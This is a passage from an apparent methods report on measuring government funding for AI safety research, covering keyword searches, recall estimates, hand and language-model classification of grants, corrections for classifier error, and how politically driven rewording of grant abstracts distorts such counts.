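Other studies have used much shorter or longer lists. Bateyko and Levy took their 13 terms from definitions in two US government memos on AI. The list includes "reinforcement learning" and "model weight" but not "computer vision" or "neural network", so it would miss both AI grants that the OECD's rule found in the example above. These gaps may matter less in long funding notices, where a listed term has more chances to appear, than in abstracts of a few hundred words.

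At the other extreme, Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) used 214 phrases from OECD expert groups to search 137 million publications in 333 fields of research. They identified 3.1 million (about 2.3%) as AI research. A longer list finds more publications, but some may not be about AI, because a phrase can have a different meaning in some of the 333 fields.

Search terms can also favor one field. F.R.S.-FNRS, the main public funder of basic research in French-speaking Belgium, searched 25,617 applications from 2016 to 2025 for technical AI research. It found 663, or 2.6%, and 84% of them were in the exact and natural sciences. The funder says this was to be expected because it built the search from subject descriptors for computer science. The 2.6% is a reasonable estimate of research on AI itself, but it would be too low for a study that also counts applications that use AI in fields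 such as biology and history.

In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) argue that keywords alone are unreliable for finding AI projects in medical research, because biomedical abstracts often mix the language of AI with that of statistics and bioinformatics. They instead had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the title, abstract and project terms of 58,746 NIH projects from fiscal year 2025 and select only those in which AI had a substantive role. It selected 9,363, or 15.9%.

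CSET's study counted only 2% of NIH grants as AI grants. Some of the difference is probably real growth, because CSET's data cover 2017 to 2023. But CSET used a category for AI as a field of research, whereas Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for any project that develops or applies AI methods. If safety spending were the same and grants were of similar value, safety's share of NIH's AI spending would be about eight times as high with CSET's denominator. The broader approach fits the definition of an AI grant that includes new research done with AI, provided the language model applies the word "substantive" correctly.

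Abbreviations also often cause errors. "AI" can stand for avian influenza, and NIH grant numbers use "AI" for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. A search that ignores word boundaries will also find "ai" inside "brain" and "train". In a health database, it is safer to treat "AI" as a non-core term or to accept it only in longer phrases such as "AI model".

### Making a list of safety terms

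An analyst can build a list of safety terms the way the OECD built its AI list. The analyst can take starting terms from the written definition of safety, then look for similar terms in safety papers and in the abstracts of known safety grants, remove the worst candidates, and divide the rest into core and non-core terms. Plausible core terms include "AI safety", "reward hacking" (when a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted) and "adversarial examples".

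The most obvious single words are too ambiguous to be core terms:

| Term | Meaning in AI safety | Other grants it would match |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing harm from AI systems | Food, medicines, roads and nuclear power |
| Robust | Able to cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Statistics that resist outliers; strong immune responses; "robust" as general praise |
| Alignment | Making AI pursue the intended aims | Comparing DNA sequences; positioning telescope mirrors; matching lessons to a curriculum |
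| Agent | An AI system that takes actions | Chemicals, microbes and buyers in economic models |

Word2vec doesn't solve this problem, because it gives each term one vector however many meanings the term has. In a database with a lot of genetics research, the vector for "alignment" will mostly reflect its use in describing DNA, so the closest terms will also be about genetics. One remedy is to train Word2vec only on AI texts. Another is to treat phrases such as "value alignment" as single terms, as Nesta's list does with "convolutional_neural".

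The OECD's rule also needs a change, because two ambiguous safety terms are not enough to identify an AI safety grant. A vaccine trial, for example, could promise both "safety" and a "robust" immune response. A better rule is to select a grant if it has one core safety term, or if it has two non-core safety terms and also passes the test for AI. This rule would still select the vaccine trial if it used machine learning, so the results are only candidates for the analyst to read.

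To decide where a term belongs, the analyst can read 50 random grants that contain it. If 45 are relevant, the term has an estimated precision of 90% and is probably good enough to be core. But with only 50 grants, the true figure could easily be as low as 79% or as high as 96%. If only half of the grants are relevant, the term could be non-core, and if almost none are, the analyst should drop it.

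The analyst should run the safety search on the whole database, including the grants the AI search did not select. Any AI safety grants it recovers belong in both the numerator and the denominator. This search would also miss Grant D, because "agent" is its only listed term. Searching for grants held by people who write alignment papers might find it.

If the analyst recovers missed safety grants but not other missed AI grants, safety's share of AI spending can come out too high. Adding missing safety programmes by hand can have the same effect. The analyst therefore needs to estimate recall for both safety grants and other AI grants.

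### Estimating recall from known grants

An analyst can test keywords the same way as subject codes, by counting how many grants on an independent list of known safety grants the search finds. Good sources for the list are funders' announcements, laboratory websites and safety papers, which often name the grants that paid for them. Every grant on the list also has to be in the database, because otherwise the analyst could mistake gaps in the database for poor keywords.

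Suppose the list has 50 grants and the search finds 30 of them. Estimated recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If the search returned $30 million of grants and 75% of that money was for safety projects, it found $22.5 million of safety spending. Dividing by the recall gives an estimated total of $37.5 million, with a range of $31 million to $49 million across the confidence interval. This calculation assumes that the missed grants are about as large as the ones found.

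The composition of the list can matter more than its length. Grants from a programme with "safe" in its name are easy to find, because applicants have every reason to use the funder's vocabulary. Suppose half of the 50 grants came from such programmes and half came from general ones, with these results:

| Source of known grants | On the list | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety programmes | 25 | 22 | 88% |
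| General programmes | 25 | 8 | 32% |
| All | 50 | 30 | 60% |

If only a fifth of the safety grants in the database come from safety programmes, overall recall is 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 32%, or about 43%. The estimated total then rises from $37.5 million to about $52 million, which is outside the original interval. Nobody knows the true split between the two kinds of programme, so it is best to show the total for several plausible splits.

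The grants that the search missed are the best source of new terms, but adding terms until the search finds all 50 known grants would make the test worthless, because the terms would have been chosen to match those particular grants. Measured recall would be 100% however many other grants the search missed. The solution is to split the known grants randomly in half before starting, use one half to improve the terms, and keep the other for a single test at the end.

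If there are too few known safety grants to estimate the keywords' recall, a second search can supply more. Suppose the keywords find 60 genuine safety grants, subject codes and programme labels find 40, and 24 are in both groups. The keywords found 24 of the 40 grants from the second search, so their estimated recall is 60%, and the database should contain about 60/0.6 = 100 safety grants. This method works only if the two searches are independent, but a grant with obvious safety vocabulary is also more likely to be in a safety programme, which makes the overlap too large. The true recall is therefore probably below 60%, and the true number of grants above 100.

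## Sorting grants into safety, capability and application

A search returns candidate grants, some of which aren't about AI. The analyst then has to decide whether each project is mainly meant to make AI safer, make it more capable, or use it in another field. FAS did this by hand for five years of NSF grants, and its analysis is probably still the closest thing to a measured safety share for a public funder.

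### How FAS sorted NSF's grants

FAS looked only at NSF's directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering, the agency's main funder of AI research, in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It searched NSF's public database for nine terms: "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "natural language processing" and "reinforcement learning", their abbreviations, and "computer vision". The search returned about 1,000 grants a year. FAS favored recall over precision because it planned to remove irrelevant grants later.

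FAS believes that the search found nearly all of the directorate's AI grants, but it reports no test of this. The nine search terms don't include "deep learning" or "neural network", so the search would miss an abstract about protecting neural networks from attack if the abstract used none of the nine.

FAS then gave every grant a random number and kept the 100 lowest for each year, which made 500 grants out of roughly 5,000. It read the title and abstract of each one and chose a primary focus from seven categories:

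| Category | What FAS put there | Example from FAS |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Work to make AI better at some task, plus general resources such as university computing clusters | A model that beats the best score on a vision test |
| Application | Existing AI methods used on another field's questions | Machine learning on weather data to test a hypothesis in climatology |
| Interpretability | Work to explain how models reach decisions | Finding which features of a résumé a ranking algorithm rewards |
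| Robustness and safety | Work to make AI reliable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Training data that teaches a vision model useful patterns rather than spurious ones |
| Fairness | Work to make models less biased | Techniques for training out racial or gender bias |
| Privacy | Work to make AI less invasive | An algorithm that learns without using private data |
| Other | Grants that aren't about AI, which FAS dropped | None given |

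A computing cluster counts as capability research even if safety researchers use it, which can raise the capability total substantially because clusters are expensive. Many NSF abstracts include promises to involve researchers from underrepresented groups, and FAS sensibly did not count those as fairness research. There is no category for alignment, so one reader could classify a grant on learning human preferences under robustness and safety, and another under capabilities.

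FAS also gave some grants a secondary or tertiary focus. For example, a grant for a method that scores better on a standard test and is also easier to interpret would have capabilities as its primary focus and interpretability as its secondary one.

### What FAS found

In most years, about 10–15% of the directorate's AI money went to grants with a primary focus on trustworthy AI. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. FAS found no clear trend in the total. Over the five years, about 18% of the money went to projects with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI. That figure includes the full value of grants with only a partial focus, although there are ways to split the money.

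Privacy was the only topic that seemed to grow. FAS reports that its share rose from 0.1% to about 5% in the summary, but from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022 in the body of the analysis. Only the final figures conflict, since 0.1% is also under 1%.

FAS also estimates that NSF's dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI were worth around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for AI research and development. That is about 2.5%, compared with the 10–15% that FAS found by reading abstracts. The comparison is rough because the $800 million covers all of NSF rather than one directorate, but it suggests that most of the money for trustworthy AI came through general programmes.

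The sample ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these figures are a poor guide to what NSF funds now. FAS asks readers to treat them cautiously.

### How much 100 grants a year can show

Suppose 60 of the 100 grants drawn for one year concern AI, and about seven of those (12%) are for trustworthy AI. The 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from roughly 6% to 23%. Each grant accounts for 1.7 percentage points, so FAS's entire 10–15% range corresponds to six to nine grants.

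Samples of this size are too small to detect trends reliably. If the true share had doubled from 10% to 20% between two years, comparing the two samples would show a statistically significant increase only about a third of the time. The lack of a visible trend is therefore weak evidence that NSF's priorities stayed the same.

The growth in privacy research could also be due to chance. With 60 AI grants a year, a share under 1% probably means one small grant, while 5–6% means three or four grants of average size. If nothing had changed, a gap at least as large as one grant against four would still occur by chance about 36% of the time. FAS found that the growth took off around 2020, so the years in between provide some further evidence, but all of the growth comes from a handful of grants.

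Combining five years would give 300 AI grants and an interval of about 9–16%, so the five-year average is a much better figure to quote than any single year's. FAS chose a 10% sample partly because it did not expect a 20% or 30% sample to shift the proportions much. That may be true, but reading 300 grants a year instead of 100 would give about 180 AI grants and narrow the yearly interval to roughly 8–18%.

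#### Large awards

These intervals count all grants equally. Intervals for the share of money would be wider, because a few large awards can dominate the total. Suppose that 57 of the 60 AI grants are worth $400,000 each and the other three are worth $5 million each, for a total of $37.8 million. The seven trustworthy AI grants make up 12% of the grants by number, but they account for 7% of the money if all seven are small and 20% if one is large.

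A standard approximation, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, converts unequal grants into an equivalent number of equal ones. If *a*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of grant *i*, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum a_i\right)^2}{\sum a_i^2}$$

For these 60 grants it is only 17, which widens the interval around 12% to roughly 3–35%.

The best solution is to read every large award, say those above $2 million, and draw a random sample only from the rest. The analyst then scales up only the results from the sample. If large awards were sampled too, a 10% sample would have a 90% chance of missing any given large research centre, and would count the centre at ten times its real size if it were drawn.

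### What a second reader adds

A larger sample doesn't help if another person would have sorted the grants differently. FAS describes many of its decisions as judgment calls and doesn't measure how often two readers would agree. It published its label for every grant, though, so someone else could check them.

The usual check is double coding. Two people sort the same grants independently, using the same written guide, and compare their labels before discussing them. A third person can then settle the disagreements.

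The simplest score is the percentage of grants on which the two coders agree, but it can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. These are the invented results for 100 AI grants:

| | Coder B: trustworthy AI | Coder B: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: trustworthy AI** | 8 | 4 |
| **Coder A: something else** | 4 | 84 |

The coders agree on 92 of the 100 grants, but coder B would have agreed with coder A on 88 by labelling every grant "something else".

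Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Each coder chooses "trustworthy AI" for 12% of the grants. By chance, they would both choose it 1.4% of the time and both reject it 77.4% of the time, so the expected agreement, *p*<sub>e</sub>, is about 0.789. With observed agreement of 0.92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789), or 0.62, compared with 0 for the coder who read nothing.

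On the scale that Silva and Oduro use for their study of conference papers, a kappa of 0.41–0.60 is moderate, 0.61–0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. But kappa can be low even when coders rarely disagree, which is the opposite of simple agreement's weakness. Silva and Oduro had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was a main aim of each paper that had passed a first screening. The models agreed 85% of the time, yet kappa was only 0.46 because 77% of the papers met the test. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way less sensitive to a dominant label, was 0.79. In the invented example, AC1 would be 0.90. An analyst could describe agreement on the same labels as substantial or almost perfect depending on the statistic, so it is better to publish the whole table.

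The direction of the coders' disagreements also affects the estimated safety share. In the table, both coders chose "trustworthy AI" for eight grants, and each chose it for four that the other did not. These disagreements cancel out, so each coder arrives at a share of 12%. If coder B had instead chosen it for all 12 of coder A's grants and eight more, they would still have agreed on 92 grants, but their shares would have been 12% and 20%.

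Coders often disagree. When CSET researchers checked ETO's labels for AI safety articles, they agreed with 75% of them. OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation* describes a similar exercise at the Research Council of Norway, where two or three case officers marked each of 559 funded projects for its effects on the climate and environment. For about 20% of the projects, two officers strongly disagreed about at least one category. The officers read the text of the applications rather than short public abstracts, so having more text doesn't eliminate disagreement.

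### Having a language model read the abstracts

A small team can sort 500 grants by hand, but not every AI grant that several agencies awarded over a decade. ETO's classifier learned from dozens of hand-written rules. More recent projects give a large language model the definitions and have it sort the texts.

A 2026 tracker of machine learning papers, the source of the frontier definition described earlier, is one of the largest examples. It used the model DeepSeek V4 Flash to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on their titles and abstracts. Each paper went into one of four classes: frontier safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as frontier safety. That share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), although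 one of the three conferences had not yet taken place in 2026.

The tracker's creators published their prompts and the model's reasoning for every paper, but their summary of the results doesn't include precision or recall against human readers. The 2019 figure limits how often the model could have wrongly selected ordinary papers, because an error rate of even 1% would have returned at least 27 papers that year instead of nine. If the error rate stayed the same, false matches explain at most about 0.3 percentage points of the 8.3%, and most of the growth is real. But the rate could have risen as safety vocabulary spread into ordinary papers about language models. The 2019 figure also doesn't show how many safety papers the model missed.

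The tracker's figure for 2025 is 6.1%, close to the 6.4% that Silva and Oduro found with a similar definition. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both teams used models from DeepSeek, which may have made the same mistakes.

Silva and Oduro partly checked for this by having Gemma 4, a model from a different family, re-sort samples of the papers. One of the researchers then labelled the cases where the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 (73%). For the initial screening, the original label was right in only 12 of 30 disagreements, mostly because they had told the original model to keep a paper when in doubt. As they acknowledge, this method can't detect papers that both models got wrong, so an analyst should also read a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

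The definition of safety probably affects the labels more than the choice of model does. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who defined safety broadly enough to include robustness and all work on explaining models. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's model labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% in its safety class. It put another 31% in its class for reliability and explanation, and 32% in general machine learning.

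#### What would have to change for grants

The tracker's four classes would not work for grants. The tracker doesn't need a class for texts that aren't about AI, because nearly every paper at a machine learning conference is about machine learning. It also has no class for applications, so if an analyst reused its prompt, a project using standard AI methods to study rainfall would probably be classed as general capabilities. The analyst needs classes like those FAS used and a rule for grants with several aims. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to assign each relevant paper to exactly one of eight safety and reliability categories. Doing the same for grants would keep the totals from overlapping, but it would leave out a mixed grant's secondary aims.

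Sorting in two stages would also suit grants. Silva and Oduro first used a cheap prompt to pick out 3,172 possible safety papers. They then used a longer prompt to classify safety as each paper's main aim, an equal aim or a side note, and removed the 31% of papers where it was a side note. This cost about 81% less than using the longer prompt on every paper. Many grant abstracts mention safety only in passing, so removing those grants could improve precision considerably.

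Most importantly, people would have to check the classifier's labels on a random sample of real grants. The sample should cover every agency in the study, because the wording of abstracts varies by agency.

### Grants that models have already sorted

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a model to sort government grants into safety, capability and application. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a language model to identify NIH's AI projects, but they were studying the adoption of AI in medical research rather than safety. The closest match in method comes from education research. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to sort NSF education awards from 1990 to 2020 by whether their aims were theoretical, practical or a balance of both.

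The researchers started with 8,715 awards, removed 73 that had no abstract, very little text or only administrative information, and deleted standard administrative wording from the rest. They then tested the prompt in three rounds on 240, 320 and 400 awards. In the first round, GPT-4 wrongly chose "balanced" for 38 awards (16%) because their abstracts contained both kinds of vocabulary without connecting the two. Adding a rule that required an explicit connection reduced this error to 7%. The final prompt also told the model not to call a project theoretical merely because it used words like "framework" or "model". A prompt for safety grants would need a similar rule for "robust" and "trustworthy".

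GPT-4 also gave a confidence score for each label. Gao and colleagues sent 961 unclear or low-confidence awards back to the model with a stricter prompt, and two people read the 280 that were still unresolved. Awards with abstracts under 100 words needed a second look about twice as often as those with longer ones (18.6% versus 9.4%). Reviewers accepted 139 of 150 high-confidence labels (93%) without changes.

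For the final test, two experts coded 600 awards without seeing GPT-4's labels. The model agreed with the experts' final label for 522 of them (87%), with a kappa of 0.80:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 85% | 87% |
| Practical | 88% | 94% |
| Balanced | 87% | 76% |

Despite these good scores, GPT-4 put only 23.5% of the 600 awards in the balanced category, compared with the experts' 27%, an undercount of 13%. The errors did not cancel out because it wrongly excluded more awards from the category than it wrongly included. Grants that combine safety with capability would probably cause similar errors, which matter a lot when the safety share is small.

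The human labels used for such a test also need to be accurate. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), five people coded 911 research abstracts, with three coders per abstract. The language model identified research methods with 90.5% precision and 99.1% recall against labels the coders had agreed on. The individual coders' kappa against those agreed labels was only 0.66. If the researchers had relied on a single coder, some of that person's mistakes would have looked like mistakes by the model.

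### Learning from researchers' own assessments

Instead of having outsiders judge projects from their abstracts, Aristodemou and colleagues started from what researchers think their work is for. Their classifier sorts research by its relevance to the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean energy or good health. OECD's *Science and new technology development for energy and the environment* explains how they trained it:

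1. In a 2021 survey, the OECD asked researchers which goal their work was most relevant to. They could also answer "none".
2. The team matched 2,014 of the respondents to a database of publications and found 11,719 that they had written between 2000 and 2021.
3. It labelled each publication with its author's answer.
4. It used the labelled texts to train a classifier built on SciBERT, a language model for scientific writing.

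The classifier gives each new text a probability for each goal and for "none", and the probabilities add up to 100%. The OECD applied it to the award records in Fundstat and divided each grant in proportion to the probabilities. For example, if a $1 million grant had a 60% probability for clean energy and 40% for industry, $600,000 would count towards the first goal and $400,000 towards the second. By this method, energy and environmental goals received about 20% of the 2023 funding in the database, which covers 19 OECD countries and several EU programmes.

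The classifier's main advantage is that it can identify relevant basic research even when the text doesn't mention the goal. For instance, it classified more than 40% of publications in chemistry journals as relevant to energy or the environment. A similar classifier for AI safety might find alignment theory grants whose abstracts contain none of the usual safety terms.

The labels are less precise than they look, however, because they describe researchers rather than projects. Each respondent gave one answer, which the team applied to an average of about six publications. If a respondent spent half their time on alignment and half on video recommendation, all their publications would get the same label.

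Researchers also tend to see their work as useful. Only 8% of the survey's respondents said their work was relevant to none of the goals, and the classifier marked 94% of publications as relevant to at least one. A large majority of AI researchers might well say yes if asked whether their work was relevant to safety. A better survey would ask about the main purpose of a specific grant and make researchers choose between safety, capability and application, with a written definition of each.

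Such a survey would have to be fairly large. If 5% of AI grants were for safety, 2,000 answers would include only about 100 safety grants. Safety researchers might also be more likely to respond, so the analyst would need to check the classifier's probabilities against a random sample of grants. Of the grants given a 30% probability of being for safety, about 30% should be for safety. Otherwise, splitting each grant's money in proportion to the probabilities will give the wrong total. The analyst should also avoid putting one person's grants in both the training and test sets, since the classifier could then score well by recognising that person's usual topics.

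### Correcting the share for classifier errors

The Research Council of Norway uses machine learning to sort more than 6,500 projects by their environmental effects. Because it needs accurate totals more than accurate labels, it tuned its classifier so that false matches and missed projects would roughly balance. This is sensible, but the balance depends on how common the category is. If the true share doubles, the classifier will miss about twice as many projects, while the number of false matches will fall slightly. The test set was also small, with about 56 projects (10% of the 559 coded by hand).

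An alternative is to measure the errors and correct for them. This requires recall and specificity, which is the share of grants outside the category that the classifier correctly leaves out. If a classifier wrongly selects 5% of the AI grants that aren't for safety, its specificity is 95%.

Suppose there are 1,000 AI grants of similar value and 80 of them (8%) are for safety. A classifier with a recall of 80%, about the same as ETO's, finds 64 of the 80. With a specificity of 95%, it also selects 46 of the other 920. It returns 110 grants in total, so the observed share is 11% instead of 8%. In general,

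$$\text{observed share}=\text{recall}\times\text{true share}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true share})$$

Rearranging this gives the correction:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Here it is (0.11 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.06/0.75, or 8%.

When the category is small, the result depends heavily on specificity. With an observed share of 11% and a recall of 80%, the corrected share would be:

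| Specificity | Corrected safety share |
|---|---|
| 99% | 12.7% |
| 97% | 10.4% |
| 95% | 8.0% |
| 92% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.4% |

Recall matters much less. With specificity at 95%, raising recall from 70% to 90% only lowers the corrected share from 9.2% to 7.1%. A specificity below 89% would make the corrected share negative, which would mean the measured error rates don't apply to this database.

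Specificity is therefore worth measuring carefully. If an analyst reads 200 non-safety grants and finds that the classifier wrongly labelled 10 of them as safety, the estimated specificity is 95%, but the true figure could easily be 91% or 97%. The corrected safety share could then be from about 3% to 10%.

Classifier errors also make growth look smaller than it is. If the true safety share doubles from 4% to 8%, this classifier's observed share rises only from 8% to 11%, because most of the grants it selects at the start are false matches. An uncorrected series would show growth of 38% instead of 100%.

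The correction assumes that recall and specificity are the same in the full database as in the test sample. An analyst can avoid this assumption by reading a random sample of the grants that the classifier selected and another of those it rejected. In the example, 58% of the selected grants and 1.8% of the rejected ones are for safety, so the true share is 0.11 × 58% + 0.89 × 1.8%, or 8%. Safety grants are so rare among the rejected ones that a sample of 200 would contain about four, so the analyst may need to read several hundred rejected grants.

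Both methods count grants, so to correct a share of the money, the analyst has to weight each grant in the test sample by its amount. It is again safest to read all the largest awards. The corrections also assume that the human labels are correct. If fashionable wording in an abstract misleads the human readers as well as the classifier, the corrected share will contain the same mistake.

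## Checking whether wording has produced the result

Software and human reviewers both classify grants by the words in the record, so the measured share for safety can change even if the research stays the same. Suppose 5% of an agency's AI grants were for safety in both 2020 and 2026. If a search found half of those safety grants in 2020 but 80% in 2026, because more abstracts used the phrase "AI safety", the measured share would rise from 2.5% to 4%, an increase of 60%, even though the true share had not changed.

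### Institutes with new names

In 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A search for "AI Safety Institute" will match grants from 2024 that mention either body but miss most of those from 2026. The British institute still funds alignment research, so a fall in the use of its old name is poor evidence that it has moved its money to other work.

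Adding "AI security" to the search terms would recover some of the lost grants, but it would also bring in projects that use AI to catch hackers, which ETO's definition excludes. Ignoring the names of institutes when counting safety terms is safer. *Stigmatizing Substance Use Terminology in Grant Abstracts Following High-Level Language Guidance*, a study of 6,065 US grants, similarly ignored "abuse", one of its search terms, where the word was part of the funder's name, the National Institute on Drug Abuse.

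A new name may also reflect new priorities. The analyst can check this by comparing the topics in the institute's calls for proposals before and after the change.

### New topics in safety research

Search terms also go out of date when researchers move to new topics. In the conference papers that Silva and Oduro studied, work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%.

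The number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, so a topic's share could fall even as its research grew. Interpretability's share fell, but the number of interpretability papers rose from 19 to about 417. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, fell from 17.6% to 0.6% of papers, although its count rose from six to about eight. The shares for 2020 are also imprecise because they are based on only 34 papers. The 95% confidence interval for interpretability's 56% share runs from about 39% to 71%.

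Changes like these can distort a count of grants in either direction. Suppose the true number of safety grants rises from 50 in 2020 to 200 in 2025:

| Search terms | Found in 2020 | Found in 2025 | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2020 | 40 of 50 | 100 of 200 | 2.5 times |
| Written in 2025 | 20 of 50 | 160 of 200 | 8 times |

The true growth is fourfold. The older list misses many recent grants about "red-teaming" and "jailbreaks", and the newer list misses older grants that use neither word.

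### The Cruz list

Politicians can also change the wording of grants. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz's Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee published a report on NSF grants that, in their view, promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist perspectives". They counted 3,483 such grants, worth over $2.05 billion.

The staff argue that NSF was rewarding applicants for identifying oppressed groups rather than for the strength of their science, and that these grants crowd out research on the physical world and damage public trust. They accept that Congress sometimes requires NSF to reach communities with fewer resources, but say these grants went further than the law required. One of their examples is a $5 million project at Arizona State University and two other institutions on "gendered racial equity" in AI education.

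To find the grants, the staff took common terms from NSF's project descriptions, added others from two DEI glossaries and ended up with 699 keywords. They then narrowed the results in stages:

| Stage | Grants left |
|---|---|
| All NSF grants awarded from 20 January 2021 to 4 April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Contains a keyword | 29,099 |
| Contains more than one keyword | 25,981 |
| Contains a relevant phrase, such as "cultural bias" instead of "bias" and "cultural" separately | 12,295 |
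| Contains more than one keyword or phrase after that check | 6,580 |
| Staff remove other uses of ambiguous words such as "black" and "barrier" | 3,514 |
| Staff read 1,461 grants and remove 31 | 3,483 |

The keywords were so broad that 90% of all NSF grants contained at least one, so the result depended mostly on the later filters.

The staff removed only 2% of the grants they read. Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* reports that one reader read 100 random grants from the list and judged that 40 fitted the description, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. The sample was small, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the staff and this reader probably applied different standards.

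About 90% of the blogger's false matches came from a sentence about outreach in an otherwise unrelated abstract. One grant was for protecting battery-free devices from attackers, and its abstract ended with a promise to promote "equitable outcomes for women in computer science". In a rebuttal, House Science Committee Democrats explain that applicants write such sentences because every NSF proposal has to describe its benefits to society, and the law lists wider participation by women and underrepresented groups as one possible benefit. They say that this text, rather than the core research, caused most of the matches.

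Other errors came from words with two meanings. ProPublica found a $470,000 grant on the evolution of mint plants that apparently made the list because of the words "diversify" and "female".

According to the Senate staff, the share of new grants centred on DEI rose from 0.29% in 2021 to 27% in 2024, although the 2024 figure covers only grants awarded by early April. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used a different list of terms and found at least one of them in 29% of NSF awards from 2015–2019 and 38% from 2023–2024. The two counts use different rules, so their percentages need not match, but the second suggests that this vocabulary was already common before 2021.

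Some of the increase may also reflect only a change in wording. The Senate staff say a White House task force told agencies to include diversity in "all aspects of science planning, execution, and communication". If so, applicants had a good reason to add the language to projects they would have proposed anyway.

### Cancelled grants and changed words

The committee released its full database in February 2025 and asked for scrutiny of the grants in it. NSF was already reviewing its existing awards, and Scientific American reports that the agency flagged those containing any of hundreds of words from the Cruz report. The House Democrats said about 10,000 awards were under review. NSF later told a court that it took its search terms for terminating grants directly from the Cruz report, according to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding*.

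The New York Times (2025) obtained a list of more than 400 cancelled awards. One funded research on AI literacy. The researcher received no official explanation but suspected that the word "misinformation" was the reason, although it is not among the committee's 699 keywords. *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports a later total of more than 1,500 cancelled grants, worth over $1 billion and mostly related to DEI.

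The Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports that DEI terms appeared in 34% of new NSF grants in 2022 and 9% in 2025. The figures come from DeepAudit, a nonprofit research group. Its director of technology warned that applicants might have described the same research in different terms, so the fall can't show how much research NSF stopped funding.

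Researchers may avoid certain words even when no agency asks them to. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economics papers, found effects in research that did not acknowledge federal funding and interprets them as a sign of self-censorship. Universities can also make rewording routine. *GrantCheck* describes an AI tool that helps them adapt the language of applications to new policies.

### How edited summaries changed NIH's totals

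The best evidence on rewording comes from NIH, because researchers could compare the old and new descriptions of the same projects. In March 2025, NIH told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from awards that did not support DEI activities. NIH's spending categories depend on the same text, so these edits could change the category totals.

Xie and colleagues followed continuing projects in NIH's category for minority health research. Of the projects whose summaries stayed the same, 99.4% kept the category the next year, compared with 15.7% of those whose new summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The projects that lost the category still had their funding.

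Reviewers then checked a random sample of 50 projects that had lost the category and judged that 42 had met its definition in 2024. They also compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming the group. The stated aims concerning the group had changed in 49 of them, while only the wording had changed in 20. Public records contain too little evidence to show how often the research itself changed.

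When the reviewers read only the new summaries, 63 of the 70 projects no longer met the definition. Even a perfect classifier would have left those projects out. An analyst needs the earlier text to identify them, but NIH's public record doesn't keep it. The best precaution is to save a dated copy of the whole database each year.

But rewording explained only part of the fall in spending. In the data Xie and colleagues analysed, funding for minority health research fell by $553.7 million in fiscal year 2025. Projects that dropped out of the category after a group was no longer named in their summaries accounted for $125 million of that, or 23%.

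### What this does to counts of fairness research

The Cruz list includes "biased", "discrimination" and "equitable", but not "fairness". A researcher could therefore avoid some of the keywords by writing "fairness" instead of "discrimination", or avoid both words by promising "reliable performance for all users".

Suppose an agency funds 100 AI fairness grants in 2024, and a search for the usual terms finds 80 of them. By 2026, the agency has cut 20 grants, and researchers have reworded 40 of the remaining 80 so that they contain none of the terms. If the search still finds 80% of the other 40, it returns 32 grants. The number of grants found has therefore fallen by 60%, although the agency funds only 20% fewer.

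An analyst would probably classify some of the reworded grants as robustness research, so spending on robustness would seem to rise. The share of spending on AI safety as a whole, which includes both topics, would change less than the total for either one.

Outreach sentences cause a different error. A search that includes "equitable" or "underrepresented" will count many of them as fairness research. When those sentences disappear, the measured total falls even if every fairness project continues. FAS avoided this error because its readers ignored outreach sentences.

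### Stated aims and passing phrases

Applicants may mention safety because a call for proposals rewards it, which is one way that "safetywashing" can enter a grant database. These two invented abstracts show the difference between a passing phrase and a real aim:

- "We will train a robot-control model on ten times as much data. Our results will contribute to safe and trustworthy AI."
- "We will measure how often a robot enters areas reserved for people when its camera fails, and build a monitor that stops it."

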